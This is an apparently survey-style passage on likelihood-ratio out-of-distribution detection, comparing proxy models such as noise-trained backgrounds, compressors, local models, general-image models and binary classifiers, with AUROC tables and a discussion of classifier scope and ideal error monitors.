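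### An explanation without backgrounds

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the success of the ratio without dividing the input into parts. They write the average log-likelihood of data from a source Q under a model P as

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P fits data from Q and is zero only if P and Q are the same. H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how spread out its data are. A detector needs only the first term, but the second can be larger. In the two-Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, the misfit lowers the average log-likelihood of the OOD data by 1.81. But their entropy is 2.30 lower than that of the normal data, so their average log-likelihood is about 0.50 higher.

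With a second model R, the entropy appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels:

E_Q[LLR(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P).

The average LLR of the OOD data is therefore low when P fits them much worse than R does. To get this result, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that P models the normal data well and that R fits the OOD data at least about as well as it fits the normal data. A background model trained on noisy clothing images might not meet the second condition for every kind of OOD image. The result is also about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector ranks individual inputs correctly.

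### Choosing the mutation rate

Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ by measuring the AUROC on a validation set of OOD data separate from the OOD data in the final test. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, they used NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they used CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale. For the bacteria, they used 60 genera that were first recorded between 2011 and 2016, none of which appear in the test.

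The best mutation rate was usually between 0.1 and 0.2, although 0.3 was best in most of the Fashion-MNIST runs. For the bacteria, μ = 0.2 was best without a weight penalty, but μ = 0.1 with a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴ was best overall.

Someone without OOD data can create some by mutating normal inputs. For the bacteria, Ren and colleagues used a mutation rate of 10 percent because the DNA of bacteria in the same family is about 90 percent identical on average. These artificial inputs led to the same choice of μ and λ as the real OOD data. For Fashion-MNIST, mutating 2 percent of pixels led to a different choice, and the AUROC on MNIST was 0.958 instead of 0.996 in the run they describe.

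Their results on NotMNIST cast some doubt on their conclusion that the settings are easy to tune. Of the nine combinations of μ and λ they tried, six gave an AUROC below 0.5 for telling the letters from clothing. The best combination reached only 0.798 on the letters, although it was almost perfect on digits. Detecting one OOD dataset well is therefore weak evidence that the method will detect another, even when both consist of simple grey characters.

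Bai and colleagues raise a similar objection for DNA. An unfamiliar fragment could come from other bacteria, a virus or human contamination, and no validation set covers all of these. In their tests, the best mutation rate was 0.1 for viruses and 0.2 for plasmids, which are small DNA molecules separate from a cell's chromosome.

### Results on images in 2019

Ren and colleagues compared the ratio with the plain likelihood and with scores from ordinary classifiers. They used PixelCNN++ as the generative model for both image pairs. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over repeated runs.

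| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Highest class probability | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| ODIN | 0.752 | 0.938 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Classifier of normal against altered inputs | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |
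| Ensemble of 5 generative models | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.628 |

The middle rows use a classifier trained on the normal classes. The highest class probability is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. The ensemble averages the class probabilities of 20 classifiers, then takes the highest. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters its input (for DNA, the input to the last layer) to make the confidence more informative. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from those typical of the nearest class.

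The ratio corrected the reversal on both pairs of image datasets. Most clothes had a positive LLR, while the LLRs of the digits clustered around zero. When Ren and colleagues mapped the contribution of each pixel, they found that the empty pixels contributed most to the likelihood and the pixels of the object contributed most to the ratio. The clothes with the lowest LLRs, which a detector would be most likely to flag by mistake, were unusual ones such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps.

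On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ODIN and the ensemble did slightly better than the ratio. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, as the ratio's average has a standard error of 0.042. ODIN and the ensemble also had the advantage of labels, which the ratio does not need. The weight penalty made almost no difference on this pair, but on Fashion-MNIST it raised the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.994.

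The last row of the table is the variance-adjusted likelihood of Choi and colleagues, which separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly with five Glow models but reached only 0.146 with five PixelCNN++ models. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the kind of generative model, and the ratio's does too. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the ratio with a noise-trained background model does not work well for variational autoencoders. The gap between datasets is smaller in these models to begin with, as SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by 0.49 bits per dimension under their autoencoder, compared with 1.18 under PixelCNN. They suggest that the short code in the middle of an autoencoder prevents it from capturing some of the information in the image.

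Ren and colleagues found that even rescaling the pixel values of Fashion-MNIST to lie between −1 and 1 lowered the ratio's AUROC on MNIST to 0.936.

A perfect classifier of normal against altered inputs, trained on equal numbers of each, has log-odds equal to the log of the ratio between their densities. The trained classifier should therefore produce the same kind of score as two generative models, yet it did no better than guessing on either image pair. Ren and colleagues suggest that the features that reveal random errors do not help to detect other OOD inputs. Digits resemble neither clothing nor noisy clothing, so any method that learns only from those two must extrapolate to score digits. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees good detection of noisy clothing but not of digits, so the ratio's success on MNIST depends on how the two generative models extrapolate.

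### The smaller gain on bacterial genomes

The bacterial data are closer to a practical problem than the image pairs. Ren and colleagues started from 11,672 genomes in a public database and took 100,000 fragments for each genus. The test fragments from both known and new genera come from genomes that became available only after the start of 2016, so all of them are new to the model, but only those from the new genera have new labels.

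The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, the best result of any method in the comparison. At 0.755, the method still ranks the fragment from a known genus as more anomalous than the one from a new genus in about one of every four random pairs. Ren and Lakshminarayanan wrote in 2019 that the accuracy was not yet high enough for real applications.

GC-content explains only part of the remaining error. On the bacterial test data, Ren and colleagues found the LLR to be roughly independent of GC-content, so the background correction largely worked as they intended. The software company Seldon, which reimplemented the method with μ = 0.2, says more cautiously in its documentation, *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection on Genomic Sequences*, that the ratio partially reduces the effect of GC-content. Bai and colleagues found that the LLR still tended to fall with GC-content for viruses and to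 rise slightly with it for plasmids.

One reason may be that DNA does not divide neatly into background and semantic positions. Every letter, including those in a motif, counts towards GC-content. Zhang and Wischik doubt that a model could learn such a division. They prefer instead to treat the ratio as a comparison between the normal data and a proxy, where "semantic" means whatever the proxy lacks.

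The assumption that both models describe the background equally well can also fail, because the noise affects the background too. Suppose a pixel is always zero in normal images. A perfect full model gives this value a probability of 1, but a perfect background model trained with μ = 0.1 gives it only about 0.9. The difference in log-likelihood is about 0.1, which is small for one pixel, but over several hundred empty pixels it would again favour emptier images. The pixel maps suggest that the background likelihoods of the models trained on Fashion-MNIST cancelled more closely than those of two perfect models would, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

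The quality of the full model also limits the ratio. Bai and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each of the ten known genera and scored each fragment by the highest of the ten likelihoods. This score did considerably better than Ren and colleagues' ratio, even without a second model to correct for the background. Correcting for sequence complexity improved it slightly more on bacteria. Most of the possible improvement therefore lay in modelling the normal data more precisely, which no choice of background model can do.

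Short fragments also contain little evidence. With their full method, Bai and colleagues reached an AUROC above 0.9 on bacterial sequences of at least 1,000 letters, which they scored by averaging the scores of their 250-letter pieces.

Genera closely related to the known ones are especially hard to detect. Across the 60 new genera, the ratio's AUROC had a correlation of 0.57 with the genetic distance to the nearest known genus, compared with 0.28 for the ensemble of 20 classifiers. The ratio did better than the ensemble on most of the new genera, but not on some of the closest. For *Lelliottia*, one of the nearest, the ratio scored 0.535 and the ensemble 0.866. For *Dietzia*, which is somewhat more distant, the ratio scored 0.796 and the ensemble 0.306. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, which an average over all genera hides.

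A classifier-based score later slightly outperformed the likelihood ratio. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested a transformer on the same bacterial benchmark, after pretraining it to fill in missing parts of DNA sequences and then training it to classify the ten genera. The transformer's Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.648 for a classifier without this pretraining and 0.755 for the 2019 ratio. Its highest class probability reached 0.735, compared with 0.658 without pretraining.

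## What to use as the second model

Zhang and Wischik write the score of every likelihood-ratio method in one form,

p_in(x) / p_proxy(x),

and compare the methods by their choice of p_proxy, the distribution that stands in for the unknown OOD data. The background model of Ren and colleagues is one choice, and stands for normal data with random errors. Even a score computed from a classifier's predicted labels corresponds to some proxy, though Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what that distribution would look like.

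The simplest proxy is a constant, which Bishop suggested in 1994. If p_proxy(x) = c for every input, then

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log c,

which ranks inputs exactly as the plain likelihood does. The plain likelihood is therefore also a ratio, one that assumes OOD inputs are spread evenly over everything possible. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, an even spread means picking each of the 3,072 pixel values at random, and almost every image made this way looks like static. This fits the earlier results, in which the likelihood separated photographs from random noise perfectly but failed on house numbers.

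### A file compressor

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used ordinary image compressors as the proxy. A lossless compressor such as PNG turns an image into a string of bits from which a computer can restore it exactly, and simple images give shorter strings. An image with a string of L bits counts as having probability 2⁻ᴸ, so 10 bits correspond to a probability of 1/1,024. The score is

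S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms divided by the number of pixel values. A higher score is more suspicious. This is the LLR with its sign reversed and the compressor as the second model. It needs no second training run and has no settings to tune apart from the choice of compressor.

The subtraction helps because a generative model's likelihood is strongly and negatively correlated with the compressed length. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood across twelve datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. Using the compressed length alone as the score gave an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. Serrà and colleagues also averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

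In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) used PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, and FLIF, a more modern compressor than PNG. Their averages, in bits per dimension, show how the score corrects the reversal.

| | CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN, −log₂ p(x) | 3.12 | 2.13 |
| FLIF, L(x) | 4.19 | 2.93 |
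| S(x) | −1.07 | −0.80 |

House numbers need fewer bits than photographs under both PixelCNN and the compressor, but PixelCNN improves on the compressor by less for house numbers. The difference is 0.27 bits per dimension, or about 830 bits per image. Serrà and colleagues suggest, as one option, flagging every input with S above zero. The average S is negative for both kinds of image, so this rule would not flag the average house number.

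With Glow and FLIF, the score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It also helped where the likelihood alone already did better than chance, raising the AUROC from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs and from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA faces. But with PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 stayed close to chance, at 0.535.

The results depend on the compressor. These are the AUROCs with Glow:

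| Normal data | OOD data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

None of the three compressors was designed for particular subjects, such as clothes or faces, yet JPEG2000 gives the best result on two of these pairs and the worst on the other two.

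The figures are also somewhat too high, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal data, and a generative model usually fits its training images better than new ones from the same source. When they treated held-out CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data as a control, Glow and FLIF gave an AUROC of 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues repeated the test with Glow and PNG, using held-out photographs as the normal data. They measured 0.754 for SVHN and 0.573 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.787 and 0.683 in the original.

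### A model of general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues used a general image model as the proxy, a generative model trained on the varied small pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images. They reasoned that a convolutional network learns much the same low-level features, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, from any set of natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood.

Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with a rank correlation above 0.96 for every pair of models. A second experiment blended pairs of images, taking the strength of each coarse or fine pattern from one image and the positions of the patterns from the other. The blends looked much more like the images that supplied the positions, but their likelihoods correlated above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the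 strengths and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the positions.

The procedure is to train a model p_g on the general images, continue training a copy of it on the normal data to get p_in, and compute

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_g(x).

The ratio of a fine-tuned language model's likelihood to its base model's likelihood has the same structure. One general model can be reused for many in-distribution datasets, whereas Ren and colleagues' method needs a new background model for each.

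The next table gives the AUROC when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and Glow is the model of it. LSUN is a collection of photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

| OOD data | No second model | PNG | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |

In the last column, the second model is PixelCNN++, a different kind of model from Glow. It fits images better than Glow does, and its advantage is larger for CIFAR-10 photographs than for house numbers. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore lowers the photographs' scores more, and the OOD house numbers again score higher than the normal photographs. A poorly matched second model can also worsen detection that worked well without one. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Glow's likelihood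 alone reached an AUROC of 0.983, and subtracting the PNG term lowered it to 0.744.

Schirrmeister and colleagues improved the results further by using the general images as outliers when training p_in. An extra term in the training loss penalises p_in for giving a general image a high probability compared with p_g. This raised the AUROC of the ratio from 0.939 to 0.986 for SVHN and from 0.668 to 0.845 for CIFAR-100. The likelihood under p_in alone then did about as well, at 0.955 and 0.849, because most of the information about the proxy was now in the first model and the second had little left to correct.

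### A model limited to nearby pixels

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh obtained a second model without any additional data, by training it on the normal images but restricting which pixels it can use. Their local model predicts each pixel only from earlier ones within a distance h:

p_local(x) = ∏ p(xᵢⱼ | earlier pixels within h rows and h columns of xᵢⱼ).

With h = 3, these are seven pixels in each of the three rows above and three pixels to the left, 24 in total. Images generated by such a model have plausible textures but show no recognisable object.

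They assume that the full model is a product of a local and a non-local part, p_full(x) ∝ p_local(x) × p_nonlocal(x). Dividing by the local model then leaves the non-local part:

p_full(x) / p_local(x) ∝ p_nonlocal(x).

The measured likelihoods, in bits per dimension, show why this separates the datasets. The models in the first three rows were trained on CIFAR-10, and those in the last three on Fashion-MNIST. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

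| Test images | Full model | Local model | Saved by the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (normal) | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST (normal) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 | −0.04 |

Distant pixels improve the full model's predictions of new images from the normal source by about 400 bits per CIFAR-10 photograph. They barely help on other images, because what the full model learned about the arrangement of clothes or vehicles does not apply there.

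The ratio reached an AUROC of 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 against CelebA, and it separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST almost perfectly. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100 because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so these results do not cover one of the hardest common tests. The distance h has to stay small because, as it grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio approaches 1 for every image.

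Using this proxy means assuming that OOD images have familiar textures in unfamiliar arrangements. The ratio could miss an image with unfamiliar textures, since both models would give it a low probability.

### A binary classifier that estimates the ratio

The methods so far train one or two generative models of whole images to obtain a single number, the ratio. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, estimate that number directly. They take equal numbers of normal images, labelled 1, and images from the proxy, labelled 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

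p_in(x) / p_proxy(x) = [P(1|x) p(x) / ½] / [P(0|x) p(x) / ½] = P(1|x) / P(0|x).

The density p(x) of the combined data cancels, so nobody has to model it. If the classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of being normal, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

This binary classifier learns only which of two datasets an image came from. It is separate from the classifier under study, which assigns labels such as "dog" or "truck", and it is trained without those labels or any output of that classifier. It estimates the same data-only score that two generative models would give.

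Ren and colleagues had tried a binary classifier of normal against randomly altered images, which did no better than guessing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used real pictures as the proxy instead, 300,000 from Tiny Images, after removing those that belong to classes in the test datasets. They also took two precautions:

- **Normal images in the proxy data.** This ensures that the proxy covers the region where the normal data lie. It puts an upper limit on the ratio but does not change how the ratio ranks images.
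- **Noise on both datasets.** Slight noise spreads the two distributions out so that they overlap. If only the proxy images were noisy, the classifier could separate the datasets by the noise and would learn nothing else about the ratio.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN and 0.859 on CIFAR-100. Schirrmeister and colleagues' generative models got similar results after training on outliers, which makes sense because both methods learn to distinguish the normal data from the same kind of general images.

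Some detectors that look different also estimate this quantity. In energy-based detection, engineers compute a number called the "energy" from the outputs of the classifier under study. They train the classifier to produce low energy on normal inputs and high energy on a set of outliers. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that the best possible energy for an input is a decreasing linear function of the probability that the input is normal rather than an outlier. An ideal binary classifier trained to separate normal inputs from outliers would therefore rank inputs in the same order.

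### Estimating the ratio for each part of a road scene

A self-driving car must detect which part of an image is unfamiliar, such as a box on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) estimates a separate ratio for each small patch of a street scene. Its proxy consists of objects cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted at random positions into street images. The DINOv2 encoder turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small binary classifier then learns to predict whether a list comes from a pasted object or an ordinary street scene.

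The method can also take these lists from the classifier under study, which is the network that labels the road scene. The score would then depend on the classifier's internal activations, but still not on its labels.

Hölle and colleagues found that an ordinary binary classifier becomes overconfident on patches unlike anything in its training data. They therefore train theirs to output two amounts of evidence, e_out for a pasted object and e_in for a street scene, and use

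p_proxy(x) / p_in(x) ≈ (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1).

If there is almost no evidence either way, the ratio is close to 1. Evidence of 3 for a pasted object and 0 for a street scene gives a ratio of 4. If the evidence for a street scene stays at 0, a ratio of 100 requires evidence of 99 for a pasted object.

At a threshold that catches 95 percent of OOD pixels, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 2.5 percent of normal pixels across five road-scene benchmarks, compared with 4.4 percent for an ordinary binary classifier with the same design. The improvement was largest on real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, where the false positive rate fell from 6.6 to 1.2 percent. These obstacles differ considerably from the pasted COCO objects.

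The caution is useful only because the proxy doesn't match the real OOD data. Hölle and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −0.4 for normal data and 0.4 for OOD data. An ordinary classifier is very confident that x = 6 is OOD, even though there is almost no training data there. But the true likelihood ratio of OOD to normal data at x = 6 is e⁴·⁸, or about 120, so the confidence would be justified if the OOD data really came from the second Gaussian.

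### No score detects every kind of OOD data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that we cannot avoid choosing a proxy. Their Proposition 1 applies to any score computed from a single input, even a score that uses perfect knowledge of p_in. If different inputs can share the same score, there is always some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing, meaning that at every threshold it flags the same share of OOD inputs as of in-distribution inputs.

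Four possible inputs are enough to show this.

| Input | Normal data | OOD source 1 | OOD source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| d | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that flags low-probability inputs would flag c and d. It would flag 20 percent of normal inputs and 20 percent of inputs from source 1, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. It gives a and b the same score, so it cannot use the fact that source 1 produces a but never b.

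A ratio with source 1 as the proxy corrects this. It flags a and c, so it catches every input from source 1, at a false positive rate of 50 percent. But it catches only 50 percent of the inputs from source 2, which is now no better than guessing.

The general proof works the same way. It starts from the distribution of normal data and moves probability between inputs that share a score. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so no threshold on the score can separate the two. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a continuous example in which they move every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The difference is obvious in a plot, but the points' densities under the Gaussian have not changed. The typicality test for single inputs also fails here, since it depends only on the density.

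Testing many inputs together helps only if the test keeps the relevant information. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a batch with the normal data using many likelihoods, each for a different group of variables, instead of one for the whole input. They point out that the test still cannot distinguish two distributions if each of these likelihoods has the same average under both.

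A wrong proxy can make the ratio perform worse than guessing. Suppose in-distribution data come from N(0, 1) and the proxy is N(2, 1). The LLR is 2 − 2x, so the detector flags large values of x. Its AUROC is about 0.92 if the OOD data come from N(2, 1), but about 0.08 if they come from N(−2, 1). Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that comparing different ratios is useful only once researchers have agreed which OOD distributions matter.

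### How well proxies carry over to new data

The binary classifier allows a direct comparison of proxies, because everything else can stay the same. Besides general images, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried a proxy made by cutting random pieces out of the normal images and enlarging them to full size. They intended this as a low-compute substitute for a local model, since it keeps textures but disrupts the overall arrangement. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

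| Normal data | OOD data | Enlarged pieces | General images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.731 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.385 | 0.905 |

The two proxies look equally good on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that most of these papers report, but they differ on LSUN. There, enlarged pieces do worse than guessing when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, and better than general images when CIFAR-100 is the normal data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that enlarged pieces do not represent a local model well. The earlier CelebA result, in which the ratio with a real local model reached 0.949, supports this.

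A proxy can also fail when the brightness of the OOD images changes. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, trained variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and used darkened or brightened CelebA faces as the OOD data. They tested likelihood ratios whose second model was trained on CIFAR-10 images altered with either random noise or blur. The table gives the AUROC at several brightness levels, where a level of 1 is the original brightness.

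| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, random noise | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

When the second model is trained on noisy images, the ratio detects bright faces and misses dark ones, and when it is trained on blurred images, the ratio does the opposite. Noise and blur barely change an image's overall brightness, so the altered images include no examples of unusual brightness. Another type of detector trained on altered images was just as unstable, with AUROCs from 0.010 to 0.950 when it used random noise.

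ROSE, the score that Choi, Yoon and colleagues propose, estimates how much the generative model's parameters would have to change to accommodate the new input, and uses no altered images. It was much steadier in this test, though Proposition 1 also applies to it. The experiment may exaggerate the weakness of ratios, because noise-trained background models were already known to work poorly with variational autoencoders.

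Zhang and Wischik say it is an open question how well proxies generalise. They note that real images from other sources have worked better as a proxy than altered normal images, and they think this is because real images are more similar to the OOD data in the tests. If so, a proxy of general photographs should be less useful for other kinds of image. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested one such case, with one type of brain scan as the normal data and three other types as OOD. The likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.533. The ratio raised it to 0.683 with Tiny Images as the proxy, and to 0.783 with a model trained on all four types of scan, including the three it was helping to detect.

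## Why the classifier does not appear in the score

A different proxy can change every score that a likelihood-ratio detector computes, but a different classifier changes none of them. The score depends on the input x, the training data and the proxy:

LLR(x) = log p_in(x; D_in) − log p_proxy(x; D_proxy).

Here D_in is the set of training inputs, and D_proxy is whatever defines the proxy, such as noisy copies of those inputs or a collection of general images. The formula does not include the classifier f or the labels used to train it.

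Suppose a laboratory replaces its bacteria classifier f with another classifier g and keeps the detector. Every DNA fragment gets the same LLR as before, so the detector's AUROC does not change. If the threshold also stays the same, the detector flags the same fragments and has the same false positive rate. This would be true even if g assigned every fragment to the wrong genus.

Scores computed from a classifier depend on how that classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that were trained differently, using 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets. Detection performance varied between the classifiers, and a classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict it. A given likelihood ratio would have had the same AUROC with all 56 because it is not computed from the classifier.

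Because the score does not depend on the classifier, an engineer can build the detector before the classifier exists, use it with several classifiers, or use it with one whose internal workings are secret.

### The best score for the benchmark task

The classifier does not appear in the score because the usual benchmark tests only whether the detector can tell in-distribution data from OOD data. Paplhám and colleagues describe this as a binary classification task, whether the OOD data are new classes, corrupted images or images from another domain. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). They point out that this ratio does not depend on p(y|x), the probability of each label, or on the penalty for predicting a wrong label.

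In such a test, no information about the classifier could improve on the true ratio. In practice, though, the ratio has to be estimated, and information about the classifier can improve on an estimate. This is how a classifier-based score could slightly outperform the likelihood ratio on bacteria.

Other tasks have different best scores. In selective prediction, a classifier may decline to answer. The best score is then the expected penalty for its answer to x, which is proportional to the probability that the classifier is wrong if every wrong label carries the same penalty. Another task is to find inputs with high regret, which is the classifier's expected penalty minus that of the best possible predictor. A blurred photograph that people label differently may have a high expected penalty but low regret, because no predictor could do much better.

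Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating a classifier's uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The ranking by OOD detection had almost no correlation with the ranking by regret (0.18 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 0.04 with less similar datasets). Chance variation does not explain this, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. The correlations between OOD detection and regret rankings were higher on photographs of faces labelled by age, at 0.64 and 0.47. Depending on the data, a method's performance at OOD detection can therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds a classifier's avoidable errors.

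### Indirect links to the classifier

The classifier can still affect a likelihood-ratio detector indirectly. The two usually share training data, so low-likelihood inputs may also get unreliable labels. This helps the detector find errors, but only those that any classifier with the same training data would likely make.

An engineer can also use the classifier's errors to choose the detector's training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tried this with a detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the classifier's internal activations for each class and flags inputs whose activations fall outside it. A few unusual training images can make a box much larger, so the researchers removed the images that the classifier had mislabelled. The detector then caught 77 percent of the classifier's errors on average, up from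 75 percent, and the share of its flags that were correct stayed at 68 percent.

The effect on a generative model would probably be smaller. The ResNet-34 classifier mislabelled only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and removing 0.25 percent of the data should barely change the density estimate.

The classifier could also affect the detector through the threshold. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, set thresholds using only the training images that the classifier labels correctly. With a likelihood ratio, this would let the classifier affect how many inputs the detector flags, but not how it ranks them. Suppose input a has an LLR of −3 and input b has an LLR of 2. Any threshold that flags b also flags a, even if the classifier labels a correctly and b incorrectly.

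### Model scope and the ideal monitor

Guérin and colleagues argue that what matters for safety is whether the classifier's answer is wrong. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

S_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct label. The ideal monitor for f flags every input outside this set and no others:

m*_f(x) = 0 if x is in S_f, and 1 otherwise.

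The ideal monitor depends on the classifier's scope, which usually differs from one classifier to another. A perfect OOD detector instead flags any input that comes from another source, regardless of what the classifier does with it.

The ideal monitor is a standard for judging detectors, and nobody should expect to build one. If one of two labels is correct for every input, knowing that f is wrong reveals the right answer, so a perfect monitor could be used to correct every mistake any classifier makes.

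Using scope also removes the need to decide where "out-of-distribution" begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The images do not become OOD at any obvious point. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier makes about three times as many errors as before, but a detector that flagged all the images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. The ideal monitor flags only the errors at every level of brightness.

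### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues then measured how well a perfect OOD detector would protect a classifier. They knew which test images were OOD, so they could simulate the detector's decisions without building one.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as normal data and paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the normal test images, and three contained adversarial examples. With two classifier architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 combinations.

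Even when the OOD images belonged to new classes, the perfect OOD detector caught less than 93 percent of the classifier's errors in the median case. It missed the errors on normal images, which it accepts by definition. It missed a larger share of the errors on altered images and adversarial examples. It also raised false alarms on these images, because the classifier still labelled many of them correctly. It raised no false alarms on new classes, because every label the classifier can give them is wrong.

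The share of errors caught depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If a share α of inputs belongs to new classes and the classifier mislabels a share e of normal inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches

α / (α + (1 − α)e)

of all errors. With e = 5 percent, it catches 95 percent of them when half of the inputs are OOD, but only 17 percent when one input in a hundred is. Where OOD inputs are rare, most errors can therefore be on ordinary inputs, and better OOD detection does nothing about those.

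The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, all of which use the classifier's outputs or activations. Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors, but it did not stand out at catching OOD images.

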